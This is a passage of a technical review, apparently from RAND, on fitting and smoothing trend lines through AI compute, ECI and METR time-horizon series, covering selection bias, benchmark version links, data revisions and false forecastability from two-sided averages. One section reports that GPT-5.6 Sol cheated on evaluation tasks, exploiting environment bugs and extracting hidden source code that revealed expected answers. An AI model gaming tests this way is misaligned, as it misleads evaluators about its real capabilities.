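# Fitting and Smoothing Trends in AI Compute, Data and Benchmark Series

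## What a trend line through AI data is, and what a forecast takes from it

A trend line is a straight line or simple curve that passes as close as possible to a set of dated measurements. Researchers fit trend lines to the history of artificial intelligence (AI) to describe how fast the field has moved, and forecasters extend them beyond the last measurement to estimate where it will be some years later. Many forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, start from an extended trend line. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) counts trends in computing power among the forecasting inputs with real predictive signal. Language models drafted this RAND review, and human researchers directed and checked it.

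Such a forecast uses only a starting level, a slope, and some idea of how widely past points scatter around the line. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the slope.

### What the series measure

A series is a set of dated measurements of one quantity, and the date is usually a model's release date. Some series measure what goes into training a model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Dataset size is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Neither quantity has a natural ceiling. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) cites data indicating that the most impressive language models of 2025 used at least 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

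Other series measure how well models perform. Loss is the error a model makes when it predicts text, so lower is better. A benchmark score is usually the share of a fixed set of test questions that a model answers correctly, so it cannot go above 100%. Models of very different ability can all score about 0% on a test that is too hard for them, or 100% on one that is too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains that the score follows an S-curve between these extremes, and it separates models only in the middle. Models tend to reach the top of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. A trend over a longer period therefore needs a scale with a wider range.

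One such scale is the time horizon, which expresses difficulty in human working time. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives each model software and research tasks for which it has human completion times, mostly from skilled people who attempted the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

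Here $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the time horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the bracket is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon means that the fitted curve crosses 50% at tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the model works unattended for two hours or that it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

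The time horizon is specific to METR's tasks, which are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. It also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different route to a long scale. It joins many benchmarks into one score per model, with a formula of the same shape, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as

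$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ the steepness of that benchmark's S-curve. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The fit estimates all three sets of numbers together from the models and benchmarks that overlap, at present Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models with scores. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences mean anything: in theory a gain of ten points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a model at 150 is not "15% better" than one at 130, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* implies when it calls absolute values meaningless. Old scores can also shift when new results enter the fit.

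### Calendar time and compute

A chart of a trend over calendar time looks like a scaling curve but shows something different. The trend chart has dates on its horizontal axis. A scaling curve plots loss against compute, model size or data, and the formula that describes it is called a scaling law. The curve shows how loss falls as training gets larger with the training method held fixed, so an analyst could draw one from models that a single laboratory trained in one month.

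To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster also needs a trend for compute growth. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to $C^{-\gamma}$, where $C$ is compute, and compute doubles every $T$ months. That part of the loss then halves every $T/\gamma$ months. With illustrative values of six months for $T$ and 0.1 for $\gamma$, halving takes five years. An error in either value changes the forecast date.

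A calendar trend combines the effects of more compute and better methods. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The trend can therefore keep its slope while the contributions of compute and methods change, or lose it when compute stops growing or methods stop improving.

### Slope, residual and doubling time

GPT-2 had a time horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3, in 2025, one of 110 minutes, some 3,300 times as long. On an ordinary chart every early model would lie flat on the floor. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so that a step from one minute to two is as tall as a step from one hour to two, and a quantity that grows by a constant percentage becomes a straight line:

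$$\log_2 h(t) = a + b\,t$$

The slope $b$ is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is $T = 1/b$ years, and the quantity grows each year by a factor of $G = 2^{1/T}$, so $T = \ln 2/\ln G$. If the left side of the equation uses natural logarithms instead, $T = \ln 2/b$. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and got a doubling time of 207 days, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 a year.

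A forecast more than a year or so ahead depends almost entirely on the slope. A 60-minute horizon grows to about 11 hours after two years if it doubles every seven months, and to 64 hours if it doubles every four. Both doubling times have been seriously considered. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at exactly 60 minutes and published three doubling times, which differ mainly in the year the fit begins. The last two columns of the table convert these doubling times.

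| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | 60 minutes becomes, after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 13 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 48 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | about 300 hours |

METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure in March 2026, so the January figures are no longer exact, but the rows differ by far more than such a correction would change them.

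Errors in the level of a trend affect a forecast much less than errors in its slope. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from o1, an OpenAI model with a 39-minute horizon, and estimates when horizons will reach one working month, or 167 hours. That takes eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by one doubling, or 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. Single horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, so that uncertainty in o1's horizon would move the date by only about 0.6 years either way. However, an error also changes the slope if it shifts only the recent models rather than all models equally. METR (2026), in a later analysis of its modelling choices, found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

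Epoch AI built the ECI as a linear scale, so it needs no logarithm and its slope is measured in points per year. Using data as of 1 September 2026, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before they answer) that set a record on release, starting with o1-mini in September 2024. The line rises by 14 points a year. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be a doubling every 130 days, close to METR's figure since 2023. The five-point rule is approximate and may have changed since the launch, so the match is little more than a plausibility check.

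A point's residual is its vertical distance from the line. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, when the line was at 160.1, so its residual was +1.6. GPT-5.3 Codex was below the line in February 2026, with a residual of −0.9.

### Smoothing

Residuals make a chart jagged, and a common response is to smooth the series before fitting anything. A filter is a rule that replaces each value by a weighted combination of the values around it. The five-point average is the simplest example, and it comes in two forms:

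$$\text{two-sided: } \tfrac{1}{5}(y_{t-2}+y_{t-1}+y_t+y_{t+1}+y_{t+2}) \qquad \text{one-sided: } \tfrac{1}{5}(y_{t-4}+y_{t-3}+y_{t-2}+y_{t-1}+y_t)$$

Gemini 3 Pro set an ECI record of 153.1 in November 2025. If we average the record-setting models in order of release, ignoring the uneven gaps between them, the one-sided average at that point covers o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and is 149.6. That is 3.5 points below the actual score, because a backward-looking average of a rising series always lags. The two-sided average is 152.9, which is much closer, but it uses the scores of GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out in December and February, so nobody could have computed it in November. For the same reason, it can't be computed for the last two models in the series, where a forecast has to begin.

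### Two processes behind one chart

A rising series can come from quite different mechanisms. Under a deterministic trend, a fixed line exists and the series departs from it only temporarily:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + e_t$$

Under a random walk with drift, there is no line to return to. The series moves each period by a constant $b$, the drift, plus an unpredictable shock, and keeps every shock for good:

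$$y_t = y_{t-1} + b + u_t$$

Over a short stretch the drift dominates, so the deterministic trend and the random walk both produce a band of points climbing to the right. For $k$ periods after the last date $n$, the deterministic trend forecasts $a + b(n+k)$, a point on the old line regardless of where the latest model landed. The random walk forecasts $y_n + bk$, a point on a new line that starts from the latest model. If the slopes are the same, the two forecasts differ by the last residual. Suppose the newest model has twice the horizon that the line would give it. Under the deterministic trend, later models should fall back towards the line. Under the random walk, the lead is permanent and every later milestone should arrive one doubling time sooner.

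A straight-line fit uses all the points, but the natural estimate of a random walk's drift is the total rise divided by the elapsed time, which depends only on the first and last points. For Epoch AI's 13 record-setters, the drift is 14.9 points a year, compared with 14 for the fitted line. Extended to 1 January 2027, the line reaches 170.0 and the random walk, starting from Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, reaches 170.9. The two forecasts are close because the last point lies close to the line. Their uncertainty differs because shocks to a random walk accumulate, spreading out with the square root of the number of periods, while departures from a fixed line do not accumulate.

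Economists developed this distinction for series such as national output, which have decades of evenly spaced observations. The two are much harder to tell apart in an AI series with a dozen irregularly spaced points.

### Forecastability

A series is forecastable to the extent that a method using only past data predicts later data better than a naive forecast does. The naive forecast might be that the next value will equal the last one. That is too easy to beat when a series climbs steadily, so a fairer baseline is the random walk with drift, which adds the average past change to the last value. However good a method's chart looks, it beats the baseline only if its average error on later data is lower, for example 80% of the baseline's error. Ho and colleagues use "naive forecast" differently, to mean the plain extension of their capability trend. Under the definition here, that extension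 is a method that must itself be tested against a simpler forecast.

A close fit to past data shows much less than people tend to assume, because almost any series that mostly rises will fit a line well. The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation in a series that the line accounts for. Kwa and colleagues report an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 for their exponential trend. This is good evidence against a straight line on an unlogged scale, which fitted the same horizons poorly. But a straight line through twelve evenly spaced points from a random walk whose typical shock is half the size of its drift will usually have an $R^2$ of about 0.98, even though no fixed line produced the points and future shocks are entirely unpredictable.

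A good fit to past data does not establish which curve the trend will follow next. Kwa and colleagues point out that the early part of a levelling-off S-curve is nearly identical to an exponential, so the same points can fit both endless growth and a plateau. They did not fit curves with more parameters to so few models because they expected those curves to follow the noise. Estimates from a short series can also be unstable. In their exploratory work, models from 2024 alone gave a doubling time of about three months, less than half the figure for the whole period. Only later data can show which curve is right, and there has been little of it so far. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting.

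Smoothing makes this harder to judge. A smoothed series lies closer to any smooth curve, which raises its $R^2$, and each value resembles the one before it, which makes the next look easy to predict. Some of this apparent predictability may be real signal that noise had hidden, and some may be an artefact of the filter, especially a two-sided filter, which mixes later observations into earlier values. The central question is how much of the apparent forecastability of AI trends comes from the filter. Most of the theory comes from economics and needs checking against AI data before anyone relies on it there.

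Each choice in making a forecast constrains the ones after it. An analyst first decides which models to include in the series and how to date them, then whether to smooth the data and how to interpret the most recent points. Next, the analyst chooses the scale and shape of the curve, then the date at which the fit begins. A forecast based on compute also needs a scaling law. Finally, the analyst tests the method on data that was not used to develop it, and the errors help set the width of the forecast interval.

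## Assembling the series

The choice of which models to include in a series can change the slope of the fitted trend. This matters most when releases become more frequent, because the usual selection methods respond differently to having more models to choose from.

### Which models to include

The simplest rule is to keep every model. A line fitted to all of them describes the average release, and laboratories often publish small models alongside their best ones. If small models make up most of the growth in releases, the average falls behind the best and the slope understates how fast the frontier moves. Least squares, the usual way to fit a line, also weights every model equally, so a year with 40 releases counts ten times as much as a year with four.

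Including only named flagship models, perhaps one per laboratory and generation, keeps the number of points per year roughly steady, so a rush of releases has little effect on the slope. But analysts have to decide which models count as flagships, and some cases are doubtful because laboratories rename and split their product lines. An analyst who settles those cases after seeing the scores can bias the slope.

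A frontier series keeps only models that beat every earlier score, which suits a forecast of the best available model. However, selection depends on measured scores, which include errors, so more releases mean more chances for a lucky error to put a model in the series.

A daily running maximum gives each date the highest score reached by then, so the series looks like a staircase. If the underlying frontier rises by $g$ points a year and a new record arrives every $d$ years, the staircase lies on average $gd/2$ below the line through the records. At 14 points a year, the ECI's recent pace, the gap is 3.5 points with a record every six months and 0.6 points with one every month. If the interval between records shrinks from six months to one month over two years, the staircase climbs by about 15.5 points a year while the frontier climbs by 14. Daily values also add rows without adding information.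 Three records a year become 365 rows, and formulas that treat the rows as independent greatly understate the uncertainty.

Linear interpolation fills in a value for each date along straight lines between records. This removes the staircase's lag and gives every month equal weight, regardless of how many models came out that month. But it keeps the surplus rows and any lucky scores. Each value between two records also depends on the later record, which wasn't available at the time.

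Whatever the inclusion rule, a series omits models that nobody measured. METR warns readers not to treat its tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations relevant to the risks of autonomous AI. In August 2026 the tracker still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A running maximum stays flat through such a gap, which lowers the slope at the end of the series.

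Including unreleased models can instead raise the slope. In November 2026 METR assessed how much AI had sped up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the estimate that Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7. That change of about 0.2 is much smaller than the width of the interval.

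Unreleased models have no release date, so an analyst might date them by the end of training. If older models are dated by release, this moves the newest points earlier and steepens the line. A single developer's series can also grow faster than the frontier for a while because the developer started behind it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up.

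### Why the best of many scores too high

Suppose several models have exactly the same ability, and each measured score is that ability plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. With two models, the higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them. The average is right in expectation. The gap has an expected size of $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, so the higher score is expected to be $s/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 0.56$s$, too high. With more models the excess keeps growing, though more and more slowly:

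| Equally able models | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best score | 0 | 0.56$s$ | 1.16$s$ | 1.54$s$ | 2.25$s$ |

A constant excess would raise the whole line without changing its slope, but an excess that grows with the number of releases makes the slope too steep. The factor-of-two uncertainty in METR's horizons corresponds to an $s$ of roughly half a doubling. If the frontier point is the best of two models in one year and the best of ten two years later, the measured frontier rises by 0.98$s$, or about half a doubling, even without any real improvement. If the true doubling time were six months, the fitted one would be about 5.3 months.

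That is close to the largest the effect could be in this example. Part of a horizon's error comes from the choice of tasks, and all models measured on the same suite share that part, so it can't favour one model over another. If the errors of any two models have correlation $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which halves it when $\rho$ is 0.75. METR notes that its intervals include variation from the choice of tasks as well as from repeated runs, and so overstate the variation between runs alone. The effect is a general statistical property of maxima, but its size in an AI series depends on how much of the error is shared, which the published intervals don't show.

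The bias is also smaller when models differ in ability by much more than $s$, because the model with the top score is then usually the best one. More releases still raise the frontier in this case, because the best of 10 models is usually better than the best of 2. This is a real gain in ability, but it continues only while the number of releases keeps growing, and going from 10 to 50 adds less than going from 2 to 10.

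Selection also affects individual models' scores. Epoch AI collects a model's results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking effort, and keeps the highest one on each benchmark. This is a sensible way to find the upper end of what a model can do, but a model with more settings has more chances of a lucky result. The rule therefore steepens the trend if newer models tend to have more settings. Epoch AI limits the number of chances by pooling only results for models with the same name and release date.

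A similar bias affects METR's scale of task lengths. METR calculates that 80% of single timed attempts by people fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. METR has therefore probably overestimated the lengths of the tasks it lists as longest, just as a top score is likely to be a lucky one. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The correction hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so the noise makes the trend steeper.

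One remedy is to rerun each record-setting model and enter only the new score in the series. The first score is then used only to choose the model, so any luck in it doesn't affect the trend. Another is to choose the models on one benchmark and measure the trend on a different one.

### Missing compute and changing benchmarks

Some forecasts need two quantities for the same model, such as its training compute and its time horizon. Costa (2026, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*) set out to forecast capability milestones from public records but audited the records instead. Costa set an evidence cutoff of 12 August 2026 and selected 62 systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight (anyone can download the trained parameters). Costa recorded each release, score and correction as a separate dated event with its source, then counted how many systems had the measurements a forecast would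 need.

Training compute is available for 43 systems and a METR horizon for 26, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, while 19 of the 27 closed ones have none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Dropping incomplete rows therefore removes the newest closed models, which probably include some of the largest training runs. A compute series built that way could level off simply because laboratories stopped publishing. Fitting the trend twice, with a low and a high guess for the missing values, is safer and shows how much the slope depends on them.

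The evidence also comes from few sources. Costa's record has 71 quantitative events, mostly benchmark results with a few field experiments and other estimates, and 52 of them (73.2%) come from METR. Weighted by share, this is equivalent to having 1.85 sources of equal size. These figures describe Costa's sample, not the whole field, because Costa chose systems for an analysis that relied on METR's horizons. Since 52 is twice 26, METR's count probably includes both a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems. Counting each system once would lower METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%.

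Costa's worry applies at either figure, because results that share tasks, scoring and fitting methods also share errors, so 52 such results can't be counted as independent confirmations. Switching to the ECI only partly solves this, because Epoch AI includes METR's time horizons among the index's benchmarks. For the same reason, the rough agreement between ECI growth and METR's doubling time is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent.

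Some of the sparseness comes from using a single version of METR's suite. METR's update log for 2025 lists several open-weight models, among them DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, which METR measured on its older suite, Time Horizon 1.0. Costa's 26 horizons come from the current one, Time Horizon 1.1. The older values might enlarge the overlap with compute, but only if an analyst can convert them. For systems measured on both suites, Costa fitted

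$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

If $\beta$ is 1, switching to the new suite multiplies every horizon by the same factor and doesn't change the doubling time. Costa estimated $\beta$ at 1.206 from seven systems, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. At that value, one doubling on the old suite corresponds to 1.206 doublings on the new one. METR's doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite. Dividing by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 days that METR found on the new suite. Much of the apparent speed-up between the two versions may therefore come from the change of tasks.

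In a single update, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which took the total from 170 to 228. It also revised 53 others and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have times from people who did them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

Seven systems are too few to determine how large the stretch is. The interval almost reaches 1, and Costa calculates that a sample like this has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take around 31 systems. Costa's fit also treats the old horizons as exact, but they also contain errors, which would bias the slope towards zero if they are independent.

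The fitted slope can depend heavily on two models. METR's January table also has seven models with values on both suites, and a least-squares line through them has a slope of 1.26. Five of the seven had horizons between 56 and 289 minutes on the old suite. The other two, both versions of GPT-4, had horizons under nine minutes, which fell by 35% and 57% on the new suite. Without these two, the slope is 1.03. Costa left out one system at a time and got slopes from 1.126 to 1.275. If Costa's seven systems are the same ones, this check would not show the effect of removing both versions of GPT-4, because at least one always stays in.

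GPT-4's horizon may also be unusually hard to estimate precisely. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated horizons for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes, the range that contains the horizons of both GPT-4 versions. A small change in success rate therefore moves the 50% point a long way in that range.

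The conversion becomes guesswork for earlier models. METR's trend since 2019 uses old-suite values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and new-suite values for later models, with no conversion between them. Extending the line with slope 1.26 would cut GPT-2's horizon from 2 seconds to 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than any task in the suite. A chart can still include the early models, but it should mark where the values switch from the old suite to the new one.

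For percentage scores, the result also depends on the scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 on the logit scale, 1.312 on raw percentages and 1.984 on their logarithms, where the logit of a score $p$ is $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$. So the relationship between the two tests can look like a constant shift or a strong stretch, depending on the scale. Costa recommends planning such links in advance by running a panel of models from across the score range on both versions.

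### Revisions and data vintages

A data vintage is the data as they stood on a given date. Vintages matter for AI series because published values change long after a model's release, sometimes without anyone rerunning the model.

In the ECI's joint fit, a result for a new model can change the score of an old one. If a model had a score $p$ on just one benchmark, its capability would be

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

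The model's $p$ never changes, but new results can change the estimates of the difficulty $D_b$ and the steepness $\alpha_b$. With $p$ at 20%, $D_b$ at 3 and $\alpha_b$ at 1, the model's estimated capability is 1.61. If later results show that the benchmark is easier than first estimated and $D_b$ falls to 2.7, the estimate falls to 1.31. On the scale Ho and colleagues used, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so this drop of 0.3 equals more than half a year's progress. They expect their method to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few models do well on them at first. In practice the shifts should be smaller, since Epoch AI drops models with fewer than four scores and each capability estimate draws on several benchmarks.

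Epoch AI anchors its scale by fixing the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 20 points apart. If new results widen the estimated gap between these two models, their scores stay the same and every other distance on the scale shrinks.

Correcting faulty benchmarks also changes the series. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, had an error rate of 43% in its three lower tiers and 40% in its top tier. Epoch AI rescales scores on the old version to account for these errors, so a raw 30% on the lower tiers becomes about 53%. If a model has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the score on the corrected version.

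METR's correction of 3 March 2026 removed a penalty term that had made every model's success curve too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses 50% at longer tasks, so the penalty raised the horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. If the error had built up steadily over two years, the correction would lengthen January's doubling time only from 89 days to about 92, a much smaller change than the cut to the newest horizons.

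Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was revised within two weeks. METR added the model to the tracker on 20 February, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, gives the first value as about 14.5 hours. The corrected value was 11 hours 59 minutes. A test of forecasts made on 1 March has to use 14.5 hours, because the lower value didn't exist yet. The choice of tasks makes an even larger difference. On METR's private tasks alone, the model's horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes. The overall figure is higher mainly because the model did very well on a few long public tasks, which Anthropic told METR it had not trained on.

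How the evaluator scores cheating can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three results for its 50% horizon:

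| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or about 20 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Whether the model belongs in a frontier series also depends on the treatment. At 11.3 hours it falls just short of Claude Opus 4.6 and sets no record, while at 71 or 270 hours it would be the last and highest point on the chart and would make the slope much steeper.

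METR released another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures for models since 2023 and since 2024. Because the fit includes new tasks and new models, the difference from either figure is weak evidence of whether progress changed pace. The new horizons also need a link to a 1.1 series before they can be added to it.

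A reanalysis of METR's data published nine days later, with public code, suggests that errors in human task times affect the level of time horizons more than the slope of their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time. It also covers only errors in human times, and changing the tasks can move the slope much more, as the switch to Time Horizon 1.1 did.

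### What to record

Costa argues that a forecast should state the benchmark version, any link between versions, the exact model and test set-up, and how far the sources depend on each other. Most of this is easy to write down when an analyst collects a value and hard to reconstruct a year later. For Claude Opus 4.6, the entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1, with the correction of 3 March 2026 |
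| Dates | Model released in February 2026; METR added it on 20 February; value changed on 3 March |
| Protocol | 50% success; public and private tasks; cheating counts as failure; agent software and token budget as METR reports them |
| Source | METR for the current value; Metavert, a secondary source, for the first one |
| Values | About 14.5 hours, then 11 hours 59 minutes |

The source field should also record who could control publication. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but outsiders can check less of the evidence behind them.

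The analyst should enter each correction as a new row and keep the old one, so that anyone can rebuild the series as it stood on an earlier date. For the ECI, this means saving the whole table at each download, since one new result can change many scores. The analyst should also write down the rule for including models before looking at the scores, and keep a list of the models excluded.

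## How two-sided smoothing makes random change look forecastable

Suppose a monthly score stays at 10 until a release in June lifts it to 15, where it remains. A centred five-point average of this series is 11 in April, 12 in May, 13 in June, 14 in July and 15 in August. The average starts to rise two months before the release because its April value includes the June score. Anyone who extends its April slope will seem to have predicted the jump, but nobody could have calculated the April value until June.

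The effect is easiest to measure on a series made up entirely of unpredictable jumps, because any forecastability that appears after smoothing must come from the filter.

### Averages of a random walk

Take the random walk with drift, $y_t = y_{t-1} + b + u_t$, and let the shocks $u_t$ be independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Write $m_t$ for the centred five-point average. Moving the window forward by one date adds $y_{t+2}$ and drops $y_{t-3}$, so the slope of the smoothed series at date $t$ is

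$$m_t - m_{t-1} = \frac{y_{t+2}-y_{t-3}}{5} = b + \tfrac{1}{5}(u_{t-2}+u_{t-1}+u_t+u_{t+1}+u_{t+2})$$

This is the drift plus the mean of five shocks, two of which have not happened yet at date $t$.

The slope at $t+1$ averages the shocks from $t-1$ to $t+3$. It shares four of its five shocks with the slope at $t$, so successive slopes have a correlation of 0.8. The smoothed series therefore has long stretches of fast and slow growth, even though successive changes in the raw series are uncorrelated.

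The smoothed slope also seems to predict the raw series. Over the next two steps the raw series changes by

$$y_{t+2}-y_t = 2b + u_{t+1} + u_{t+2}$$

and the smoothed slope at $t$ already contains both of these shocks. Its covariance with the change is $2\sigma^2/5$, its own variance is $\sigma^2/5$, and the variance of the change is $2\sigma^2$. The share of the variance that the slope "explains" is

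$$R^2 = \frac{(2\sigma^2/5)^2}{(\sigma^2/5)(2\sigma^2)} = 0.4$$

The true share is zero, because nothing known at date $t$ helps to predict $u_{t+1}$ or $u_{t+2}$. A real $R^2$ of 0.4 would be impressive, cutting the typical error to 77% of the error of the random walk with drift. The regression coefficient is misleading too. It equals exactly 2, as it would if the smoothed slope at $t$ were the best forecast of growth in each of the next two periods, so an analyst looking for momentum would wrongly conclude that it exists.

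The same steps work for any window of $2k+1$ points and any forecast $h$ steps ahead:

$$R^2 = \frac{h}{2k+1} \;\text{ for } h \le k, \qquad R^2 = \frac{k^2}{(2k+1)\,h} \;\text{ for } h > k$$

The false share peaks at $k/(2k+1)$, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the window does. This peak is one third for a three-point average, 0.4 for five points, and close to one half for wide windows. The share shrinks at longer range. With monthly data and a 13-month window, the smoothed slope seems to explain 46% of the variance of the next six months' change but only 12% over two years. The artefact is therefore a bigger danger for claims about momentum over the coming months than for forecasts several years ahead.

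A trailing average uses no future data, because its slope at $t$ depends only on the shocks from $t-4$ to $t$. But consecutive slopes still share four of their five shocks.

| Five-point average of a random walk | Centred | Trailing |
|---|---|---|
| Shocks in the slope at date $t$ | $t-2$ to $t+2$ | $t-4$ to $t$ |
| Correlation of successive slopes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of the next two-step raw change "explained" | 40% | 0% |

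If smoothed growth is high this month, it will usually be high next month too, even with a trailing average. This persistence is not evidence of where the raw series will go.

### The Hodrick-Prescott filter

Economists have studied this problem mostly in the Hodrick-Prescott (HP) filter, which Robert Hodrick and Edward Prescott proposed in 1981 to separate an economy's long-run trend from its business cycle. The method has older roots in actuarial work. Mei, Phillips and Shi (2022), in *The boosted HP filter is more general than you might think*, trace its formal development to a paper by Whittaker in 1923. The filter picks the trend values $g_t$ that minimise

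$$\sum_t (y_t-g_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \big[(g_t-g_{t-1})-(g_{t-1}-g_{t-2})\big]^2$$

The first sum penalises distance from the data, and the second penalises changes in the slope of the trend. The penalty $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. When $\lambda$ is zero, the trend is the same as the data, and as $\lambda$ grows, the trend approaches a straight regression line. For quarterly data, economists almost always set $\lambda$ to 1600. Hodrick and Prescott reasoned that a large quarterly deviation from trend would be about 5% and a large quarterly change in the trend's growth about one eighth of a percent. The ratio of these two figures is 40, and they set $\lambda$ to its square, 1600.

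Every value of the HP trend is a weighted combination of all the observations, both before and after it. At $\lambda = 1600$ the weights halve roughly every six quarters, so a trend value in the middle of the sample depends heavily on observations from the following two or three years.

A statistical model leads to the same trend:

$$y_t = g_t + c_t, \qquad g_t = 2g_{t-1} - g_{t-2} + v_t$$

In this model the slope of the trend follows a random walk with shocks $v_t$, and the data depart from the trend by independent noise $c_t$. If an analyst knows nothing in advance about the starting level and slope, and sets $\lambda$ to the variance of $c_t$ divided by the variance of $v_t$, the HP trend is exactly the best linear estimate of the trend from the whole sample. The Kalman smoother computes this estimate, using data from both before and after each date to estimate the hidden trend. The Kalman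 filter is one-sided and uses only data up to that date.

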